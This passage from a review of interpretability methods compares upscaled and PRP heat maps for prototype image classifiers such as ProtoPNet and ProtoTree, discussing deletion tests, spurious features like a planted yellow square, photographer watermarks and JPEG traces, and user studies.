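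The shorter paper by Xu-Darme and colleagues describes deletion as colouring the pixels black. If a prototype responds to a bird's black eye, painting the eye black changes the response very little, so a map that correctly marks the eye gets a poor score. Another colour would cause the same problem for parts of that colour. Replacing the pixels with noise has a different drawback, because the network can respond to the noise, as two of the stop-sign prototypes did.

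Insertion and deletion tests can give conflicting results for a map even when nothing is wrong with the map or the test pictures. For example, a cell might respond strongly if either a red stripe or a black eye is present. If a picture contains both, a map that ranks the stripe first does very well in an insertion test, because the stripe alone restores the score. The same map does badly in a deletion test until the eye is removed too, because the eye alone keeps the score high.

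In three of the four comparisons, the researchers had developed the method they found best. Developers know their own method best and choose the test, so these results are weaker evidence, though not necessarily wrong. Xu-Darme and colleagues had developed neither PRP nor SmoothGrad, which makes their result the strongest evidence for PRP over upscaling. Their result covers only the deletion of small areas on two types of network.

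A more informative experiment would run both tests on the same trained networks. It would start every method from the same cell, apply the same blur to all maps, and record both the original cell and the best match anywhere. Drawing the maps for several backbones of different depths would show whether PRP's poorer result on ResNet-50 was an exception.

### Agreement between heat maps

Another approach is to check whether heat maps from different methods look alike. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) compared ProtoPNet's own maps with those from several post-hoc methods on microscope images of lymph nodes. The maps from SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records the change in the output, were most similar to ProtoPNet's.

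Agreement with ProtoPNet's map is weak evidence of faithfulness, because if that map marks the wrong place, a method that agrees with it does too. Two methods can also agree merely because both mark the middle of the picture.

### What QuanProto measures

Schlinge and colleagues built QuanProto, an open-source library with 22 measures for prototype networks, 13 of them new. They chose PRP to draw the prototypes, partly because of the results from Xu-Darme and colleagues. Every network in their evaluation uses PRP, so comparing the networks can't show whether PRP is better than upscaling.

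Six of the measures do test the PRP map itself. They belong to the milder misalignment test, which adds noise outside a box around the map's top 5% of pixels. In the similarity map, the software measures the best match's strength and position, the overall strength and the pattern of high values. In the PRP map, it measures the strength of the relevance and the location of the box. Separate measures are useful because the similarity score can stay stable even when the best match has moved to another part of the bird.

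The box makes the test unreliable when the map's top pixels are scattered. If a few of them lie near opposite corners, the box covers almost the whole photograph, which leaves hardly anything to disturb and gives the map a nearly perfect result. The deletion test doesn't have this problem because it deletes the same number of pixels for every map.

QuanProto also found that in ProtoPNet, the best-matching prototypes differed little in their location on the grid. PIPNet, a newer network that treats each entry of the feature vector as a prototype, separated them almost perfectly. PRP could therefore often produce nearly identical maps for different prototypes in ProtoPNet, whereas in PIPNet the maps should differ at least in location.

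PIPNet's matches were also the most stable in position and strength after small changes to the whole photograph. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewards the network for assigning two altered versions of the same image region to the same prototype.

### Birds with removable parts

Most of the problems with deletion come from the unnatural pictures it produces. FunnyBirds (2023) avoids this with computer-drawn birds, each built from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Researchers can redraw a bird without one of its parts, leaving a clean background where the part was. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings resembles pictures the network was trained on.

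To test a heat map, one can remove each part of the image in turn and measure how much the network's output changes. If removing the beak lowers a score by 4 and removing the tail lowers it by 1, a faithful map should give the beak more importance than the tail. This test could compare upscaled and PRP maps of the same ProtoPNet, using a prototype's similarity score as the output.

The method works at the level of whole parts, so it can't show whether PRP's fine lines within a beak are more accurate than an even patch over it. A network trained on simple drawings may also rely on different features from one trained on photographs of real birds.

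## What the heat maps lead people to believe about a model

People usually look at a heat map to decide something about the network, such as whether to trust it or which prototype to remove. An inaccurate map can hide a real fault or suggest one that doesn't exist, and both have happened with prototype networks.

### A yellow square on the stop signs

Gautam and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed ProtoPNet to sort traffic signs into five classes. They pasted a yellow square resembling a sticky note onto every stop sign in the training set. The network then recognised 100% of test stop signs with the square, but only 6.5% of the same signs without it.

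None of the upscaled pictures of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two seemed to cover part of it. Removing those two prototypes lowered accuracy on marked signs from 100% to 21.6%, so at first the model seemed to have stopped relying on the square. But when Gautam and colleagues retrained the final layer, which reweighs the remaining prototypes, accuracy on marked signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%.

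This result shows, without any heat map, that other prototypes contributed to the fault. Retraining the final layer changes only the weights that multiply the similarity scores. The backbone and the other 48 prototypes stay the same, so each of these prototypes scores a given picture exactly as before. The marked and clean test pictures differ only in the square. If none of the remaining prototypes responded to it, both versions of a sign would get identical scores, and the network would recognise both or neither. But it recognised 88.8% of one version and 38.2% of the other, so some of these prototypes must have responded to the square.

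The experiment doesn't identify those prototypes. They could even belong to other classes, if their scores fall when the square appears.

Removing the two prototypes raised accuracy on clean signs from 6.5% to 38.2%, which could not happen with ProtoPNet's starting weights. With those weights, a stop-sign prototype always adds to the stop-sign score and subtracts from the others, so removing it can only make the network less likely to answer "stop sign". The final layer must have learned quite different weights, which makes the accuracy before retraining hard to interpret.

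### Fewer marked signs, and a backdoor

Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment with the square on half of the training stop signs. They also built a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker adds to the training data. For this they put the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed limits. In each case they removed the prototypes that the upscaled pictures pointed to. The table gives the share of stop signs that the network recognised as stop signs:

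| Training set | Test signs | All prototypes | Suspects removed | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | Clean | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on half | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Clean | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor | With square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | Clean | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

In the backdoor network, only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes appeared to show the trigger square. Removing that prototype barely helped. The network still recognised 96.0% of clean stop signs but only 6.5% of the same signs with the square, so the square must have acted through other prototypes as well. It may have raised the scores of other speed-limit prototypes, lowered those of stop-sign prototypes, or both.

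The middle rows are less informative. A network that recognises about 94% of clean signs has learned the sign itself, and it could recognise most marked signs even if no prototype responded to the square. The PRP maps that marked the square for all ten stop-sign prototypes come from this network. The strong result from removing prototypes comes from a different network, trained with the square on every sign, so it does not test those ten maps. It does support the general claim that such a fault can spread over many prototypes.

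Gautam and colleagues concluded that removing prototypes would not work and proposed cleaning the training set instead. Their method sorts the training pictures into two groups by comparing their PRP maps, one per prototype. The best of five algorithms separated marked from clean pictures with 100% accuracy when half the signs had the square, 98% when a fifth had it, and 99% for the backdoor.

That is useful for finding suspicious pictures, but it is weaker evidence that PRP shows what the network used, because a map that only followed the square's sharp edges might separate the two groups just as well.

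### Letters or grass

About 15–20% of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection, carry a photographer's watermark, a fault that nobody planted. The upscaled similarity map for one horse prototype marks the lower left corner, which contains both grass and the watermark. A viewer might conclude that the network uses grass to recognize horses. The PRP map of the same prototype marks the watermark's letters.

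The fix depends on which reading is correct. A network that relies on grass needs training pictures of horses on other ground, while one that relies on the watermark needs pictures with the letters cropped out or painted over.

The PRP result is probably correct, because an earlier study found the same shortcut in a different network, but the letters' sharp edges leave some doubt. Painting over the watermark and measuring the prototype's score again would settle this. Gautam and colleagues compared pictures with and without an artefact only for the traffic signs.

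### Background that the network may not have used

Xu-Darme and colleagues studied the opposite mistake, in which the heat map makes a network look worse than it is. They took the top 2% of pixels in each map (about 1,004) and counted how many lay inside the outline of the bird. If fewer than 5% of those pixels (about 50) did, they classed the explanation as background.

The first number in each pair is the share of prototypes that ended up on the background, and the second is the share of matching regions in test photographs:

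| Network | Backbone | Upscaling | PRP | SmoothGrad × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 8.7% / 14.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | ResNet-50 | 2.0% / 8.8% | 1.3% / 8.0% | 1.0% / 6.1% |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 10% / 16.6% | 11.4% / 19.9% |

Over a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of the matches in test photographs show background when judged by the upscaled pictures, but only one prototype does when judged by PRP. In one example, upscaling marks branches in both the prototype's picture and the test photograph, so the network seems to be comparing branches. The PRP and SmoothGrad maps for the same example include the bird.

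The "sky background" on the white-breasted nuthatch's route through ProtoTree may be a false alarm of this kind.

The differences are much smaller for ProtoPNet, where the cropped photographs leave less background to mark.

### Why landing on the bird proves little

These figures alone can't show which method is right, because overlap with the object is evidence that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful to what the network uses. If a network recognised a bird species by the branch it sits on, a faithful map would mark the branch and fail this test, while a method that always marked the bird would pass.

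Scattered pixels also meet the 5% limit easily. If a bird covers a quarter of the photograph, 1,004 randomly chosen pixels will include about 250 on the bird, five times the number required. A solid patch of the same size could miss the bird. On this measure, random dots would score about as well as PRP. But SmoothGrad's maps are also finely detailed, and 8.7% of its ProtoTree prototypes failed, so a pixel-level map doesn't pass automatically.

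The deletion test provides the better argument that the maps raised a false alarm about the background. Removing the pixels that ProtoTree's upscaled maps ranked highest hardly changed the similarity, so most of the marked background can't have mattered much to the match. This discredits the upscaled maps, but it doesn't prove that the background played no part. A PRP map with 6% of its top pixels on the bird and 94% around it would still pass the deletion test. Swapping the background and measuring the score again would be a more direct test.

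With VGG-19, all three methods, even PRP, placed at least 10% of ProtoPNet's prototypes on the background, which makes a real bias more likely in that network.

False alarms do harm when people act on them. The survey by Elhadri and colleagues describes tools that let users flag misleading prototypes, which the network then learns to suppress. A user who trusted the upscaled pictures of ProtoTree would flag about 70 of its roughly 200 prototypes, though most of those 70 may be sound. The survey warns that such feedback can lower a network's accuracy when the network's features don't match human intuition.

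### The right place, for an unknown reason

Even a perfectly placed heat map doesn't show which feature of the marked area the network responded to. If the map marks a bird's head, the network might have responded to the head's colour, its shape, the pattern of its feathers or something people can't see.

Chen and colleagues report that the image patches closest to a prototype generally share one concept. For example, the patches closest to one prototype showed only heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another showed only yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers.

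Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that for ProtoPNet's reasoning to make sense to a person, patches the network scores as similar should also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They found counterexamples in both directions.

The first experiment used an image of a correctly classified bird whose head matched a head prototype. The researchers searched for small pixel changes that would lower the similarity to that prototype at the head and raise it at the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of its range, and a person could not see the difference. Afterwards, the network still named the right species but matched the head prototype to the stomach, in one case with a higher score than the head had received before.

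Even an accurate heat map can't help here. After the change, the network does find its best match at the stomach, so a map that marks the stomach has the location right, but it doesn't show that the meaning of the match is wrong.

This is a worst case, and Hoffmann and colleagues call it "not overly surprising", since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such attacks. Their main evidence is a set of examples from three networks, with no figure for how often the attack succeeds.

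The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 bird species at random and saved their training pictures as heavily compressed JPEG files (20% quality). A similar difference could easily arise when someone collects pictures from several sources. They then showed the trained networks compressed and original versions of a test picture from one of the compressed species. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but in the published examples the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the original. The networks had learned to recognize the species partly by traces of compression.

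The fault resembles the yellow square, but a good heat map can expose the square because it has a location, while compression affects the whole photograph, including the bird's head. Heat maps of both versions could mark the head, and the viewer could not tell from them that the network was responding to compression. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this more dangerous in medical imaging than with birds, because few people can judge by eye whether two scans ought to match. Training on altered pictures made the networks more robust but less accurate.

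### Changing one property at a time

Two of ProtoTree's developers had already proposed a way to find out what a prototype responds to. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change one property of a photograph and measure how much the similarity score drops. They use five changes:

- shifting all the hues, which turns a blue bird purple,
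- mixing the picture with a grey copy of itself, which lowers the saturation,
- mixing it with a uniform grey, which lowers the contrast,
- bending it along a wave, which distorts shapes,
- smoothing away fine detail, which weakens the texture.

They set the strength of each change so that all five shift the backbone's output by the same average amount. They also compare the score at the same grid position before and after each change, so a second match elsewhere can't hide the drop.

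To get one result per prototype, they average the drops over all training pictures, weighting each picture by its similarity to the prototype. Suppose three pictures have similarities of 6, 4 and 0.5, and shifting the hue lowers them by 1.5, 1 and 0. The plain average is 0.83, but the third picture barely contains the prototype, so it is weak evidence of how the prototype responds to hue. The weighted average is (1.5 × 6 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 0.5) / 10.5, or about 1.24.

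Nauta and colleagues applied this to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes. Saturation and contrast had moderate effects throughout, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. Some results contradicted what the pictures suggested:

- One prototype shows webbed feet. Shape hardly mattered to it and hue mattered most, and birds of other species with red feet also scored highly. The prototype seems to stand for red feet.
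- Another shows a red eye, but hue had little influence. Its best matches in other species include birds with black eyes, and what they share is a pattern of light and dark stripes around the eye.
- Four prototypes of the white pelican look almost the same to a person. One responded mainly to shape and contrast, two to hue and one to texture.

In the first two cases, the viewer would expect the wrong birds to match even if the upscaled map and the PRP map both marked exactly the right spot.

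The evidence that the scores are reliable is weaker. Nauta and colleagues compared the scores from training and test pictures and report no significant difference, but they support this with extremely small p-values, which normally indicate a difference in the test they used. The examples of the red feet and striped eyes are more convincing because anyone can look at the matching birds.

The method changes the whole photograph, so if shifting the hue lowers the score, the important colour could be that of the leaves behind the bird. Researchers could use a heat map to test the property and the location together, by changing the hue only inside the area it marks and then only outside it.

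It can also find only the properties someone thought to change. JPEG compression isn't on the list, although the smoothing step might remove some of its traces.

According to Elhadri and colleagues, the later network LucidPPN separates colour from the other properties by design but still leaves shape and texture mixed. ProtoConcepts helps by showing several patches for each prototype instead of one, but the viewer still has to guess what the patches have in common. A vision-language model could describe a prototype in words, but the description would be based only on what that second model detects in the picture.

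### What people made of the explanations

Studies with users test a different link in the chain, namely what people conclude from the pictures.

*HIVE* (2021), published at a conference in 2022, compared four kinds of explanation using tasks that people with little knowledge of machine learning could do. The four were Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, which adds up evidence from a heat map to reach its prediction. In one task, participants rated how similar a prototype and its match looked. Elhadri and colleagues report that these ratings differed clearly from the networks' similarity scores. In their example from the study, ProtoTree gives scores between 0.960 and 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match, to pairs that may look quite different to a person.

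*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these questions. It argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable because people use such scales differently. It also points out that *HIVE* sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, which the networks use. The second objection has some merit for upscaled pictures, because a viewer can't tell a strong match from a weak one without the score. But it doesn't account for the gap, because even a score of 0.99 wouldn't make two dissimilar patches look alike.

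Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people only the prototypes of a class and asked them to pick the class from ten everyday ones, such as "snowmobile". The participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful for identifying the class.

The guessing game favours ProtoPNet because each of its prototypes belongs to one class, while ProtoTree's early prototypes are shared by many classes. High accuracy in the game also doesn't show that people understood the network. Some snowmobile prototypes show the entire vehicle, so anyone could name the class from the picture, even if the network had responded only to the snow.

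The same paper covers PRP, but only through its authors' own judgment of some examples. For the western grebe, PRP marked the edges of the upper body, and they found this more convincing than the upscaled region. For the red-breasted merganser, the upscaled map showed the back of the head while PRP marked the beak, a result they call incoherent. They conclude that PRP "does not conclusively contribute to better interpretability". This is a fair report of how the maps look to a viewer, but the difference between the two merganser maps doesn't show which one was wrong.

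### Prototypes that mix several things

Researchers have more recently examined whether a prototype stands for only one concept. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) showed people the ten image patches that most activated a PIPNet prototype. If the patches seemed to mix two concepts, such as heads and wings, the participant sorted them into two groups. The software then split the prototype in two and retrained only the two new prototypes.

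The study had 54 participants, 18 for each of three collections:

| Collection | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged more consistent | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

Participants saw only ten prototypes per collection, which an algorithm had picked because their patches formed the most clearly separate groups. The figures therefore show that people mostly agree with the algorithm about the worst cases. The first column doesn't mean that nine in ten bird prototypes are muddled, and it is still unknown how common such cases are.

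The second column may be somewhat too favorable, because participants were judging splits they had just asked for. But an independent measure also improved. On the birds, the average share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part rose from 84% to 90%, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

Michalski and colleagues suspect that agreement on pets was low because these prototypes mix more than two concepts and participants divided them in different ways. A prototype that seems clear to the person who adjusted it may therefore confuse the next user.

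Michalski and colleagues also rely on spatial correspondence, because they treat each grid position as a small region of the photograph and cut their patches accordingly. If the value at that position came from somewhere else, the patches would show the wrong parts, and a consistent prototype could look inconsistent. The same doubt applies to their comparison of older networks, in which the share for the most common part is 44% for ProtoPNet and only 13% for ProtoTree. Upscaling often missed the relevant pixels in ProtoTree, so misplaced patches could partly explain its low share. Locating the patches with PRP and repeating the count would show how much they affected it.

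### Upscaled and propagated maps in front of users

None of these user studies compared what people concluded from upscaled and PRP maps of the same prototypes. The claim that PRP helps users find faults is therefore based on researchers' own reading of the maps.

The nearest comparison is the black-border study by Achtibat and colleagues, in which people did worse with plain LRP maps than with Grad-CAM. The study used an ordinary classifier without prototypes.

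A coarse map can show a black border well because the border is large, but a finer map might be better for a small watermark on grass. The stop-sign networks would suit a proper comparison, because the researchers know which of them learned to rely on the square. One group of participants could see upscaled maps and another PRP maps, with both groups seeing networks trained with and without the square. Each participant would say whether the network relies on the square, and their answers would show how often people miss a real fault and how often they report one that isn't there.
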